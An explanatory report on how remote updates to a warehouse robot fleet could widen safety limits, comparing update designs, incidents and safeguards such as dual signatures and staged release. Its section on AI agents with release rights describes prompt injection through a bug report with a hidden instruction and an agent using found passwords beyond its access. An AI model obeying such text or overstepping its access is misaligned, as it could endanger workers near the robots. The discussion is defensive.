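In December 2025, CISA, the UK's NCSC and agencies from five other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). NCSC's connectivity principles followed on 15 January 2026, according to ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian partner. Both are voluntary and written mainly for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water, but a warehouse operator can still use most of the advice.

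NCSC recommends that every connection start from inside the industrial network. Outsiders who need access, such as a manufacturer's support staff, should connect to an intermediate server in a separate segment. The site gateway fills this role. CISA similarly prefers systems that push data out to an AI model without giving the model permanent access to the industrial network.

This works well for a model that predicts when a motor will fail, because the data only has to travel outwards. A model that directs a robot also has to send proposals back. If only the robot can open the connection, outsiders can't start one, but a compromised AI service can still return a harmful proposal through it. The gateway can check that each reply is a proposed motion and not a change to a setting. The safety controller then has to keep that motion within the safety limits.

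CISA advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". For a robot fleet, this should cover less obvious decisions, such as whether an area is empty, which approved set of limits applies and whether a robot may restart after a protective stop. A mistake in any of these can put someone in front of a robot that is moving too fast.

The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of industrial equipment unless a human is involved. The logistics firm can't follow this literally, because if each of its 2,000 robots receives a new proposal every ten seconds, someone would have to approve 200 a second. People can still approve the kinds of task, the areas and the limits in advance, but then it matters more that the AI service can't change them.

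CISA also suggests asking suppliers whether their products can work without continuous access to the supplier's cloud, and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. NCSC calls for an isolation plan that is tested regularly. For the fleet, this would mean disconnecting the cloud service during a quiet shift and checking whether the robots finish their jobs with ordinary programs, park safely or stop in the aisles. The safety limits should work exactly as they did before the disconnection.

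Recent reports suggest that such a disconnection may have to happen quickly. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models went from a breach at the network's perimeter to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* covers a CISA alert of 30 November 2026 that reported numerous real incidents involving AI-driven attack tools, without giving a number. CISA said the tools exploit the same weaknesses as before but work faster and on more targets. Zones therefore remain useful, but the firm should name people on every shift who may disconnect the site without waiting for a manager.

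### The conduits that stay open

Zones often fail through ordinary mistakes. CISA warns that segmentation "alone is not foolproof", because someone can bridge an isolated network, misconfigure a virtual network or set access rules too loosely. A technician may add a temporary rule to fix a fault and forget to remove it. The operator should test the rules by trying to send a forbidden message from outside each zone to a robot that is out of service, and repeat the test after changes to the network.

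Even when every zone rule works, a harmful change can still arrive through a permitted conduit. Suppose the maker releases firmware for the safety controller that mistakenly raises the default speed limit. The file comes from the maker's usual address in the expected format, so the gateway lets it through. The task controller passes it on unopened, and the safety controller accepts it because the signature is valid.

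An intruder at the maker could cause the same result deliberately. CISA reports that attackers have compromised software updates from trusted suppliers. The firm could block firmware from the conduit, but it would then have to install security fixes by hand on 2,000 robots. It could also open the conduit only for planned updates, as NCSC advises for connections that need not be permanent. That would give an intruder less time to send something, but would not help if the planned update were itself harmful. In that case, the number of robots affected would depend on how many accept the update through the fleet channel before someone notices.

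## Whether one fleet update could widen the limits on every robot

A single update can widen the limits on a whole fleet if it reaches the safety controllers, which enforce those limits, and takes effect without anyone present at the robots. Both conditions depend on how the maker has connected the fleet's update channel to the controllers. An operator can check this by tracing an update from the computer that builds it to the robot's next restart.

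### From build to restart

Suppose the logistics firm sends a new AI model to its 2,000 robots. Details vary between makers, but the release might go like this:

1. The build server packs the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the program that runs them and a file of settings into one package.
2. The build server signs the package with the release key.
3. An engineer uploads the package to the update server, which keeps a list of the version each robot should run.
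4. The engineer picks a group of robots, such as one test robot, one hall or the whole fleet, and assigns the new version to it.
5. Each robot contacts the update server every five minutes and downloads the package if its assigned version has changed.
6. The installer, a program on the robot, checks the signature and copies each part of the package to its place.
7. The robot restarts and runs the new version.

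Some makers may run one update server for all their customers, in which case a single release could reach other firms' robots as well.

Changes to settings spread much faster than new models. Sending 5 gigabytes of model weights to each of 2,000 robots over a shared connection of one gigabit per second would take about 22 hours. A 10-kilobyte safety configuration would reach them all in about five minutes, most of it spent waiting for robots to make their next scheduled contact with the server. An engineer who spots a fault in a new model during the rollout can still keep it off part of the fleet, but new limits would reach every robot before anyone had checked the first one.

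### What the limits may share with the AI model

Model weights, safety settings and ordinary settings, such as the volume of the warning beep, may pass through the same stages of the update process. Each shared stage gives someone who works on models a way to affect the safety limits.

| Stage | What all three may share | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Build | One build server | Someone who can edit a model release adds a safety setting to it |
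| Signature | One release key | A program that signs weekly models also signs new limits |
| Update server | One login | Anyone who can assign a model version can assign a set of limits |
| Robot groups | One list of groups | A limit meant for a fenced hall goes to every robot that runs the same model |
| Installer | One program that can write everywhere | A faulty package overwrites the limits |
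| Restart | One restart for everything | New limits take effect at a moment when staff expect a restart anyway |

A shared update server does little harm if the safety controller checks a separate signature on its own files, because the server then only stores and forwards them. A shared installer is more dangerous because it needs permission to replace programs on the task controller, and on some robots it may also pass firmware and settings to the safety controller. A package can also include a script that the installer runs to prepare the robot for the new version, so a package labelled as a model update can change anything the installer can change.

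People also put safety settings in the wrong file by accident. When the firm buys longer grippers, the engineer who looks after ordinary settings may add the new length to the next model release without knowing that the safety controller uses it to calculate tool speed. Calibration data is easy to misplace in the same way. Shah (2019), in *Security Landscape for Robotics*, pointed out that a robot's controller or main computer may hold the calibration values for all its parts, so anyone who takes over that computer can corrupt them. The robot might then move in unintended ways even if its operator did everything correctly. The review is old, but this risk is a good reason to ask the maker where the calibration values are stored.

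### Four designs and three causes

A maker can connect the fleet channel to the limits in four ways:

- In the isolated design, no data path leads from the fleet channel to the safety controller.
- In the confirmed design, the channel can deliver new limits or safety firmware, but they take effect only after a person at the robot confirms them.
- In the signed design, the safety controller accepts anything with a valid signature.
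- In the shared design, the computer that runs the AI model also enforces the limits.

A harmful update can come from someone with a stolen credential, an honest mistake in a release, or a maker's decision to widen the limits. The table gives the likely result for each combination.

| Design | Stolen credential | Mistaken release | Maker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Stored limits stay as they are | Spreads only as fast as technicians install it | Needs a visit to every robot |
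| Confirmed | Needs a person's help at every robot | Stops at the first robot if someone tests it properly | Needs agreement at every robot |
| Signed | Reaches every robot if the thief can get a file signed | Reaches every robot in the chosen group | Reaches every robot, unless the operator must sign too |
| Shared | Reaches every robot, perhaps through a model update | Reaches every robot in the group, perhaps through a change that nobody connected with safety | Reaches every robot, perhaps without notice |

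### No path to the safety controller

If the robots have the isolated design, a thief with the fleet login and the release key could install an unsafe model on all 2,000. The robots might then drive at people, but the safety controllers would still hold them to 0.5 m/s. The thief could also stop the entire fleet, which would cost the firm a lot of money but wouldn't widen any limit. Force limits have weaker protection than speed limits, because the task controller may still supply the payload value that the safety controller uses to estimate force.

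The maker will sometimes have to correct the safety firmware, and technicians then carry the new version to each robot on a USB stick. If that version contains a wrong default speed, the technicians will copy the mistake to every robot they update. Ten technicians would need more than eight working days to update the whole fleet, and a speed test on the first robot would reveal the mistake. If they skip the tests, the wrong speed will still reach every robot, and isolation will only have delayed it by those eight days.

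A maker that wanted wider limits would have to persuade the operator to make all those visits. Changing robots before delivery would be easier. A robot bought next year may arrive with firmware that the existing 2,000 don't have, so the operator should compare every new robot and every replacement controller with the approved configuration before it starts work.

A settings screen doesn't prove that a path is closed. In a safety notice about arms running versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0 of its software, Universal Robots reported that network services could be running although the screen showed them as disabled. If someone had also opened the arm's network ports, which are closed on delivery, an outside party might have been able to move the arm while a person within reach was controlling it from the teach pendant. Universal Robots knew of no such case and considered one unlikely. The notice concerns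 motion, not safety settings, but an operator who copied "disabled" from the screen into the inventory could have recorded a running service as disabled.

Universal Robots fixed the fault in version 5.25.1 and told customers to install that version or a later one. The main drawback of isolation is that a person has to go to each robot to fix a fault in the safety firmware, and the robot keeps the fault until then.

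### A path that ends with a person at the robot

With the confirmed design, a thief can send new limits to 2,000 safety controllers within minutes, but the controllers only store them until somebody at each robot presses the button. The thief's best opportunity would be the day of a planned update, when technicians expect a request to confirm something. They can catch the false request if they compare the display with a paper copy of the approved values.

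What the person confirms matters as much as their presence. Hospital infusion pumps, for example, deliver drugs into a patient's vein and can store a drug library, a list of drugs with dose limits that help catch a nurse's typing mistakes. ICS-CERT's *Hospira LifeCare PCA Infusion System Vulnerabilities* (2015), an advisory from the US government's response team for industrial control systems, reported that LifeCare pumps could accept drug libraries, software updates and settings from an unauthorised source. Hospira, the maker, replied that nobody could operate the pump remotely, because a clinician had to stand at it and enter the dose.

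The clinician confirmed the dose, but not the limit meant to catch a wrong dose. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation, quoted a report in *Wired* that a new library could alter the limits and potentially allow a deadly dose. If a nurse typed 50 instead of 5, a pump with an altered library might give no warning. A robot has the same gap if new limits take effect when the person on site presses a button to restart it or begin the day's work.

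Eight days later, ICS-CERT's *Hospira LifeCare PCA Infusion System Vulnerabilities (Update A)* (2015) described a new pump version, still under review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that was intended to prevent unauthorised changes to the library. Hospitals with no better option were to disconnect the pumps from the wireless network and update each library by hand, which ICS-CERT called labour-intensive and prone to entry errors.

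Hospira's Symbiq pump had a more serious weakness. *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (ICS-CERT, 2015) reports that an attacker could combine this weakness with earlier ones to control the pump remotely. Hospira had already planned to retire the Symbiq on 31 May 2015 and remove it from the market by December. The American Hospital Association (2015) reported that the FDA knew of no harm to patients and no unauthorised access in a hospital, but urged hospitals to switch pumps as soon as possible.

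The pumps are evidence that a maker can protect a routine action but leave its limits unprotected. They are poor evidence about robots that check signatures, because the pumps did not verify where a library came from. A clinician is also at the pump whenever a dose changes, while a warehouse robot may run for months without anyone looking at its settings.

A person who compares only the numbers can miss a mistake in a release. Suppose new safety firmware averages the robot's speed over one second instead of a tenth of a second. The display still shows a limit of 0.5 m/s, but a robot that jumped from standstill to 1.0 m/s could now travel at that speed for half a second before the average exceeded the limit, instead of a twentieth of a second. Only a test with a short, fast movement would find this. If the new firmware is already running when the person checks the display, a faulty version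 may also show the wrong values, so the old firmware should show the proposed values before it hands over.

A maker can get technicians to confirm wider limits by putting them in the same release as a security fix. Technicians then have to accept both or neither, and few operators would leave a known security hole open to avoid wider limits that the maker describes as harmless. The purchase contract should therefore require the maker to release security fixes separately from changes to limits.

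### A path that accepts any valid signature

The signed design needs no visits, so one release can change the limits on all 2,000 robots in an afternoon. Someone who steals only the login to the update server can't create new limits, but may be able to send out limits that have already been signed, such as the fast set for an empty hall. Creating new limits requires a signature, and a stolen login to the build server may be enough to get one.

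Signatures don't protect against a mistaken release, because the maker signs the mistake too. CrowdStrike, a security company whose software runs on its customers' Windows computers, made such a mistake on 19 July 2024. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The file crashed computers that received it in that time. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices, according to Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (2024).

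CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the attack-detection rules in the file and the program on customers' computers. One type of rule had 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules of that type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, and the computer crashed when the program tried to read the missing value. The separate program that CrowdStrike used to check such files before release assumed that all 21 values would be supplied, so it passed the file.

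CrowdStrike tried new versions of its software on its own computers and then on early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. The file that caused the crash was configuration data, which CrowdStrike released without those stages and without letting customers delay it. The company has since added staged release and customer control for these files. A robot's safety parameters are also configuration data, and a firm might easily test each new firmware version for weeks while sending new parameters to every robot at once.

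Experience had also made the company too confident. It had released four rules of the same type between March and April without trouble, and it listed this among its reasons for releasing the new ones. An operator who has changed limits remotely four times without an accident would have equally weak grounds for trusting the fifth change.

Recovering the computers took much longer than withdrawing the update. On 29 July, ten days after the crash, CrowdStrike counted about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers online. Withdrawal of a bad robot update would likewise not reach any robot that had switched off or lost its connection after installing it.

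A raised speed limit would be harder to notice than millions of crashed computers. A robot whose software crashes will normally stop, but one with a higher speed limit may go on delivering boxes as before, so a fleet would probably keep the wrong limit for much longer than 78 minutes.

If the maker decides to widen a limit, every controller with the signed design will accept the maker's signature on the new settings file. An operator can prevent this by requiring two signatures, one from the maker and one from the operator or integrator. An attacker would then have to steal keys from two firms, and the maker could not widen a limit without the second signer's consent. The rule has to cover firmware as well as settings, because new firmware could drop the requirement for the second signature. Few operators can examine firmware line by line, but they can refuse to sign it until they have tested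 it on one robot.

The draft European standard would accept the signed design even at its highest level. CENELEC counts an update to safety-related firmware as an intervention, meaning any change to software or data, legitimate or not, that alters the machine's behaviour. At level 3, each person, program or device that intervenes needs a unique identity and specific privileges, and the machine must reject input that does not fit strict rules for its context. Such rules could block a speed of 5.0 m/s, but probably not 1.0 m/s on a robot that sometimes works in a fenced area. The draft's own scheme does not require a person at the robot for any of its protections. Makers who use the alternative based on IEC 62443 need only Security Level 2 for controlling who may do what, which does not include dual approval.

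The CENELEC draft also covers only the machine's side of an outside connection. It excludes external systems and services, so it would put no requirements on an update server in the maker's data centre, where a thief could do the most damage.

### Limits on the computer that runs the model

In the shared design, any person or program that can release a model may also be able to widen a limit. The firm releases a model every week, so more people and programs need that right than if the firm only changed limits twice a year. If 15 employees and three programs can publish models, a thief could target any of 18 credentials.

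Mistakes are also more likely, because engineers may not realise that their work affects safety. For example, if boxes keep falling over when robots brake, an engineer might reduce the braking from 1 m/s² to 0.3 m/s² in the next release. A robot travelling at 0.5 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds would then need 0.57 m to stop instead of 0.28 m. If its protective field reaches 0.5 m ahead, the robot would still be moving at about 0.2 m/s when it reached a person standing at the edge of the field, even though its speed limit and protective field are exactly as the integrator approved them.

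By contrast, a remote update in 2018 improved a car's braking. Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products, found that a Tesla Model 3 needed 152 feet (46 m) to stop from 60 mph, more than a large pickup truck needed. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised a fix within days. Morris (2018), in *Tesla Starts Delivering Update to Improve Model 3 Braking Performance*, reported that Tesla began sending it out on Friday, 25 May. With the new antilock braking software, the car stopped in 133 feet (41 m) when Consumer Reports repeated the test. Consumer Reports' director of auto testing, who had tested more than 1,000 cars in 19 years, had never seen an update do this.

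Tesla could therefore use its own update channel to change the stopping distance of cars already on the road, without a garage visit. The latest software also changed how drivers adjusted the mirrors and steering wheel, which the testers discovered while using the car. A robot maker could likewise combine a braking change with a menu change, and an operator who read only the headline of the release notes might miss one of them.

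This was an improvement, though, and Tesla made it in response to public criticism. The case doesn't show how many people at Tesla could have released a worse version, or which checks would have stopped them. An independent organisation also measured the car before and after the update. Most robot operators have no such organisation to rely on, so they would have to repeat the stopping test themselves after every release that affects the motors.

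On a robot with the shared design, the maker could widen a limit as part of any weekly release. The operator could not reject that change separately, because the limits would not be in their own file and the change would not need the operator's signature. The operator's only protection would be to keep the robots on the current version until it had tested the next one, which would also delay security fixes.

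### When a maker removes a limit on purpose

In January 2025, the drone maker DJI changed a limit that its drones had enforced for years through geofencing, which compares a drone's position with a map of restricted areas. According to DJI, its drones would not normally enter sensitive places or take off there (Fortune, 2015). Users with verified accounts could temporarily unlock some of those places.

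DJI (2025) announced that, from 13 January, its apps in the United States would show the former no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones". The app would warn pilots, who could decide whether to fly on. DJI had made the same change in the UK and several EU countries from January 2024. Pilots received it by connecting the app to the internet and tapping "Update" in a pop-up message.

DJI defended the decision by saying that aviation regulators hold the pilot responsible and had never made geofencing compulsory. It said its map did not always match the official one. It also said that pilots who got immediate official approval still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request, which could delay public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. DJI reported no evidence that the change had increased risk in Europe.

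The point about delays is strong, since a limit that keeps a rescue drone on the ground can also lead to deaths. DJI's claim that the system had always been educational and never an enforcement tool is much weaker, because it had stopped DJI's drones from entering restricted airspace.

Likewise, a robot maker could reason that the operator is responsible for the site and that the old limit only gets in the way. People who work beside the robots, like people under a drone's flight path, would have no part in the decision. The pilot's tap on "Update" did not protect the people below, because the pilot gained freedom from the change. An operator whose robots would move more boxes under a wider limit would also benefit, so the person who confirms the change should be responsible for safety and not for output.

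DJI announced its change publicly, and the feature it changed was one it had added voluntarily. An industrial robot's limits are part of a risk assessment for a particular site, and an operator who accepts wider limits has to assess the site again, which makes a quiet removal less likely. DJI's drones are a closer comparison for consumer and service robots whose limits no standard requires.

### AI agents with release rights

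The credential in these examples could also belong to an AI agent that the firm uses to write, test and publish software. If somebody set up the agent's account by copying an engineer's, the agent might publish a harmful release without stealing a credential. An outsider might also influence the agent through text it reads while working, such as a bug report with a hidden instruction to restore the "correct" speed limit.

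An agent might use access rights beyond those on its own account. Release systems often contain passwords in scripts, and a capable agent can find them. In the Booz Allen laboratory test that Townsend described, AI models moved between networks within minutes. Those models were acting as attackers, so the test doesn't show that an agent doing ordinary work would do the same. It does suggest that an operator shouldn't assume an agent can't get from the model release system to the safety system.

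In the isolated design, an agent cannot use its release rights to widen a stored limit. In the confirmed design, the agent can only propose a change, but it might also write the message asking technicians to confirm it, and a fluent explanation could persuade them to accept a wrong value. A person who has checked the values should therefore write the change request. In the signed design, the outcome depends on whether the agent can get a safety file signed. In the shared design, permission to publish a model may be enough to widen the limits.

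A firm can still let an agent build the release package, run the tests and prepare the notes, while a person reviews the differences from the last version and publishes it. If the firm wants the agent to publish model updates too, it can restrict the agent's account to a group of ten test robots and prevent it from adding robots to the group. A second agent running on the same AI model is a weak reviewer, because it may overlook the same mistake. CENELEC includes software processes among the entities that need a unique identity at level 3. Each agent would then have its own account, which the firm could close without locking out an engineer.

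### What makers state about remote safety updates

Makers' documents from 2025 and 2026 describe how an engineer installs an update or loads a configuration, but they don't explain whether the limits can be changed another way, which the operator also needs to know.

Universal Robots comes closest to the confirmed design. Its *Release note Software version 5.26.x* (2026) offers version 5.26.0, released on 10 July 2026, as a download, so the customer decides when to install it. With the documented USB method on PolyScope X, a person at the arm starts the installation, but this is a weaker check than comparing old and new limits.

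ABB's 2025 guide to SafeMove describes a design closer to the signed one, but with user rights instead of a signature. If the firm gave a fleet program the rights to load a safety configuration and restart the controller, the program could do both on every controller it could reach. The synchronisation step on the CRB 15000 needs someone nearby during setup, but this doesn't show that every later change needs a person.

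Mobile robots are harder to classify. MiR has fixed the default-password weakness, but it is unclear whether its current fleet software can deliver safety firmware. Omron's requirement to repeat the risk assessment also covers remote changes but does not prevent them.

We could not establish which design any particular humanoid maker uses. An operator should assume the shared design until the maker identifies the device that enforces each limit and explains who can update it. If a robot relies partly on its AI model to stop when a person comes near, as Google DeepMind's models are meant to, an update to the model weights could change that behaviour even if the limits in a separate safety controller stay the same.

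| Robots | Closest design on the makers' documents | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots arms | Confirmed, for software updates | Whether the cloud service or a remote login can change safety settings |
| ABB arms with SafeMove | Signed, with user rights instead of a signature | Whether a fleet service can use those rights |
| MiR mobile robots | Unknown for current software | Whether the fleet software can reach the safety controller |
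| Humanoids | Unknown; assume shared | Which device enforces the limits and who can update it |

An operator can partly answer this question by testing one robot that is out of service. An engineer lowers the speed limit slightly in a copy of the robot's safety configuration, for example from 0.5 to 0.45 m/s, and sends the file through the fleet channel. If the limit in force changes with nobody at the robot, the channel can alter safety settings. The engineer then tries 0.55 m/s, because a robot may accept tighter limits remotely but refuse wider ones.

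The test covers settings but not firmware, because an operator can't make a faulty but harmless firmware version to send. The maker therefore has to state in writing whether the fleet channel can replace the safety controller's program, who holds the key, and whether a person at the robot can refuse the update.

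## Releasing a legitimate change of limits to a fleet

An operator that has closed the remote routes still has to change limits sometimes, because aisles move, tools change and customers want faster delivery. Suppose the logistics firm keeps its 2,000 robots in ten warehouses of 200 and wants to raise their speed limit near people from 0.5 to 0.6 m/s. A mistake in this change could affect as many robots as an attack. The firm therefore needs a fixed procedure that catches a wrong value early and makes it easy to reverse.

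### From request to withdrawal

1. A warehouse manager writes a request that names the robots, the old and new values and the reason.
2. A safety engineer reviews the hazards at the new value and decides what else has to change with it.
3. The people who hold the signing keys compare the file with the review and sign it.
4. Technicians try the new limit on one robot that is out of service, then on a small group at work.
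5. The firm releases the limit to larger groups, with a pause after each one.
6. At each site, technicians confirm the limit at the robots and validate it before the robots return to automatic operation.
7. If a robot stops late, touches someone or does anything else the review did not predict, the firm withdraws the limit everywhere.

The request should estimate the benefit so the reviewer can weigh it against the added risk. If a robot spends 30% of its time driving at the limit, going 20% faster saves about 5% of its working time. But the kinetic energy of a 200 kg robot rises from 25 to 36 joules, and its stopping distance from about 0.28 to 0.36 m. A protective field that reaches 0.5 m ahead still covers the new distance, but the margin shrinks from about 0.22 to 0.14 m.

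The reviewer should answer for safety, not output, and should compare the complete old and new files.

### Update systems that survive a stolen key

The Update Framework (TUF) is a public design for software update systems that limits what a thief can do with one stolen key. It divides the signing among four roles:

| Role | What it signs | Where the key normally is |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline |
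| Targets | The name, size and hash of every approved file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current lists | Often on a server |
| Timestamp | A short statement of which snapshot is the latest | On a server |

A device checking for an update verifies the root list, then the timestamp, the snapshot, the list of approved files and finally the file itself. Someone who steals only the timestamp key can hide new releases from the device for a while but can't add a file. Someone who steals the targets key, which signs the list of approved files, also needs the snapshot and timestamp keys before devices will accept a new list.

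Every signed statement has an expiry date. Without one, an attacker who controls the network could keep sending a device last year's list, with its signatures intact, and the device would never detect that a fix existed. The timestamp may expire after a day and the root list after a year.

A role can also require several signatures, for example from any two of three key holders. If a thief has a 2% chance of getting each key in a year, and the three thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least two is about 0.12%. Keeping all three keys in the same drawer would remove this protection, because one theft could take them all. When the owner replaces a root key, enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new keys must sign the new root list, so that a device can accept the change without anyone visiting it.

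Uptane extends this design to cars, whose many small computers need different software, by adding a second list. The image repository, signed with offline keys, lists every approved file. The director repository, which runs on a server, assigns files to each vehicle after the vehicle reports what it has installed. A computer in the car installs a file only if it matches both lists. Someone who breaks into the director can choose among approved files but can't approve new ones.

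Uptane allows computers with little memory to do a weaker check, called partial verification, in which they read only the director's list and rely on a stronger computer in the car to check the other list. A robot's safety controller should not work this way, because it would be relying on the task controller for that check.

### Two lists for safety limits

For limits, the offline list would contain the approved safety configurations, and the second list would specify which robot gets which configuration and when. Signers could come from the maker, the integrator and the operator, with signatures required from any two.

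An approved software version is usually acceptable on every device it fits, but an approved limit suits only the site it was approved for. A thief who controlled the second list could therefore do serious harm just by sending approved files to the wrong robots. To prevent this, the offline list should pair each configuration's hash with the robot's serial number. The signers then approve the pairing as well as the file, and the server controls only when the file is sent.

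One signature can cover a list of 2,000 entries, which would take up 100 kilobytes at about 50 bytes each. A separate list for each warehouse would take up 10 kilobytes, and a small safety controller could more easily check it by itself.

When a list expires, the robot should refuse to install anything from it but keep the limits it already has. A robot that dropped its limits after a month offline would be less safe than one with no expiry dates. The safety controller also needs a signed source of time, because the task controller could otherwise set the clock back.

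None of this catches a wrong number that two people signed in good faith.

### A ceiling that no update can exceed

A ceiling stored on the robot can catch some of those mistakes, but the maker's own maximum is often too high to help. On a robot built to drive at 2 m/s, for example, it would allow a mistaken limit of 1.0 m/s. The integrator should therefore be able to store a lower ceiling for the site.

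The integrator can use the length of the protective field to choose the maximum speed limit that the safety controller will accept. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1 m/s², a robot at speed v needs 0.3v + v²/2 metres to stop. It can stop within a 0.5 m field at speeds up to about 0.74 m/s, so the integrator might store 0.7 m/s as the maximum. The safety controller would then accept the planned limit of 0.6 m/s and reject 1.0 m/s, whoever had signed the change. A speed of 0.7 m/s may still be unsafe, because the calculation leaves out people who walk towards the robot and floors that are more slippery than expected.

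A ceiling on speed alone is not enough, because a file could keep the speed at 0.6 m/s but shorten the protective field to 0.3 m, and the robot would stop too late. The robot also needs a minimum field length or a rule that compares the field with the stopping distance. A ceiling is little help for payload, where a value can be wrong by being too low as well as too high.

A bad configuration file cannot exceed a ceiling stored in firmware, but new firmware can remove it. Storing the ceiling in a separate device that the fleet channel cannot reach gives stronger protection. Some motor drives have their own speed-limiting safety function, which an engineer can set by cable during installation. The drive would then stop the wheels at 0.7 m/s even if the safety controller had faulty new firmware.

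Raising such a ceiling takes a visit to every robot. Setting it far above the current limit reduces the number of visits but stops few mistakes. On a robot that accepts any signed file without confirmation on site, I would set the ceiling just above the current limit despite the many visits, because nothing else prevents a wrong signed value from taking effect.

### What a staged release can detect

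Suppose the new limit is wrong for the aisles in a way the review missed. A robot does 200 jobs a day. On one job in 20 it drives faster than the old limit near people, and on one in 1,000 somebody steps in front of it. If these are independent, both happen on one job in 20,000. The widened limit then causes a noticeable event, such as a late stop, once in 100 robot-days (one robot working for one day).

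The chance of seeing at least one event is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance per robot-day and n is the number of robot-days. Twenty trial robots have an 18% chance of revealing the problem in one day and about a 75% chance in seven. The table shows how the chance changes for rarer events when each group runs for a week.

| Event happens once in | 20 robots | 200 robots | 2,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
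| 100 robot-days | about 75% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 robot-days | 13% | about 75% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 robot-days | 1.4% | 13% | about 75% |

An event in the bottom row would happen about once every five days across the whole fleet, but twenty robots would have to run for about four years for the event to have a 95% chance of occurring at least once.

A week without events among 20 robots is weak evidence that the event rate is low. Even if events occurred on 2.1% of robot-days, the 20 robots would have about a 1 in 20 chance of a week without any, and the full fleet would have about 42 events a day.

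Crashes are much easier to catch. If a faulty update crashes half of the robots that install it, about ten of the 20 trial robots fail at the first restart, and the chance that all 20 escape is one in a million. A robot that crashes also drops off the network, so the firm finds out without anyone reporting it. Staging would have worked well for the CrowdStrike file of 2024, which crashed computers soon after they received it. A widened limit does harm only when a robot moves fast while a person is near, and the firm may not hear about it. If people report one late stop in five, the chance of detection in the trial week falls from about 75% to 24%.

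The firm can improve these odds by looking for problems before they cause noticeable events. Technicians can drive each trial robot towards a large box at the new limit and measure where it stops, which would reveal a wrong braking distance on the first afternoon. The robots can also record every protective stop that leaves less than 10 cm to spare. If such stops are ten times as common as noticeable events, 20 robots have an 88% chance of recording at least one in a single day.

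The firm should also choose trial robots to cover ramps, heavy loads, worn brakes and the busiest shift, rather than pick them at random. If 5% of the fleet works on ramps, a random sample of 20 robots has a 36% chance of including none that do.

### Validation at each site

A successful trial in one warehouse doesn't validate the limit in the other nine. Suppose the floor in the seventh warehouse is dusty, and robots there brake at only 0.5 m/s². At the old limit they need 0.40 m to stop, which is within the 0.5 m field. At the new limit of 0.6 m/s they need 0.54 m, so the new limit is acceptable only on the clean floor.

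At each site, a qualified person should measure the robot's top speed and its stopping distance with the heaviest load on the worst stretch of floor. They should also test the protective field from each side and confirm that the robot has the approved configuration. The firm should record the measured distances, because "passed" alone will not help the next reviewer.

Whether every robot needs the full test is a matter of judgement. If five of a warehouse's 200 robots have worn brakes, testing 20 at random has a 59% chance of missing all five. A reasonable compromise is to run the full test on a few robots for each kind of floor and load, and a short speed and stopping test on every robot. A technician has to visit each robot anyway, because the rule is that limits can be widened only at the robot. At 20 minutes per robot, a warehouse takes about 67 hours, or just over four working days for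 two technicians. With a trial week and then one warehouse a week, the release would take 11 weeks. The safest place to save time is in later warehouses that closely resemble ones already finished.

### Taking a limit back

Going back to 0.5 m/s tightens the limit, so the firm can do it remotely once the robots have parked. Because of rollback protection, the integrator should sign the old values under a higher version number before the release. Only the maker can do this for firmware, and the operator should ask for it before installing anything.

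The firm should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the change, such as two unexplained late stops or any contact with a person. The person in charge of a shift should be able to order the withdrawal without asking the manager who requested the change.

Some robots will be switched off or out of range when an order to withdraw a new limit goes out. A trial limit that expires automatically can deal with this. For example, the safety controller could accept 0.6 m/s for 14 days and then return to 0.5 m/s unless somebody had confirmed the new value as permanent. A robot that missed the withdrawal would still go back to the old limit. If this mechanism fails, the robot will usually run slower than intended, which is the safer error.

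### Fast security fixes and slow safety approval

Eleven weeks is acceptable for releasing a higher speed limit but far too long for fixing a security hole that attackers already use. However, a security fix for the safety controller changes the software that stops the robot, and if the change slows the stop, someone can be injured.

Machine makers traditionally approved one version of the software and then avoided changing it. Sjoerd van der Zwaan argued in March 2026 that this no longer works because security threats require continuing patches, and that makers should instead test continuously as the software changes. His firm, Solid Sands, sells compiler test suites, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the need for patches does conflict with keeping approved software unchanged. If a maker issued a fix every month and each fix required a 20-minute visit to every robot, the logistics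 firm would spend 8,000 hours a year on the visits.

The most effective way to reduce the visits is to keep the safety controller small and off the network. Most security holes are in software that handles network messages, and if that software runs only on the task controller, most fixes don't change the safety functions. If two of the 12 yearly fixes affected the safety controller, the visits would take about 1,300 hours instead of 8,000. This helps only owners of robots built this way.

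For the remaining fixes, the maker can run a fixed set of timing and stopping tests on every version and hand over the results, so that the operator repeats only the short test on site. During this testing, the operator can close the conduit that the attack would use. Closing it may stop the AI model from directing the robots for a few days, and some firms would rather leave it open and accept the risk. That seems a mistake if the vulnerability lets an attacker access the safety limits, since the robots can still run ordinary programs with the conduit closed.

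Someone also has to decide between the two risks, and safety and security specialists may define risk differently. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, explain that safety engineers traditionally multiply the likelihood of a hazard by its severity, while security engineers also weigh threats, access and damage to the business. They describe a framework in which the two groups work separately but exchange information and settle trade-offs at agreed points. For a fleet, one such point would be the arrival of a security fix, when a named person from each group would have perhaps two days to settle the trade-off.

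### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

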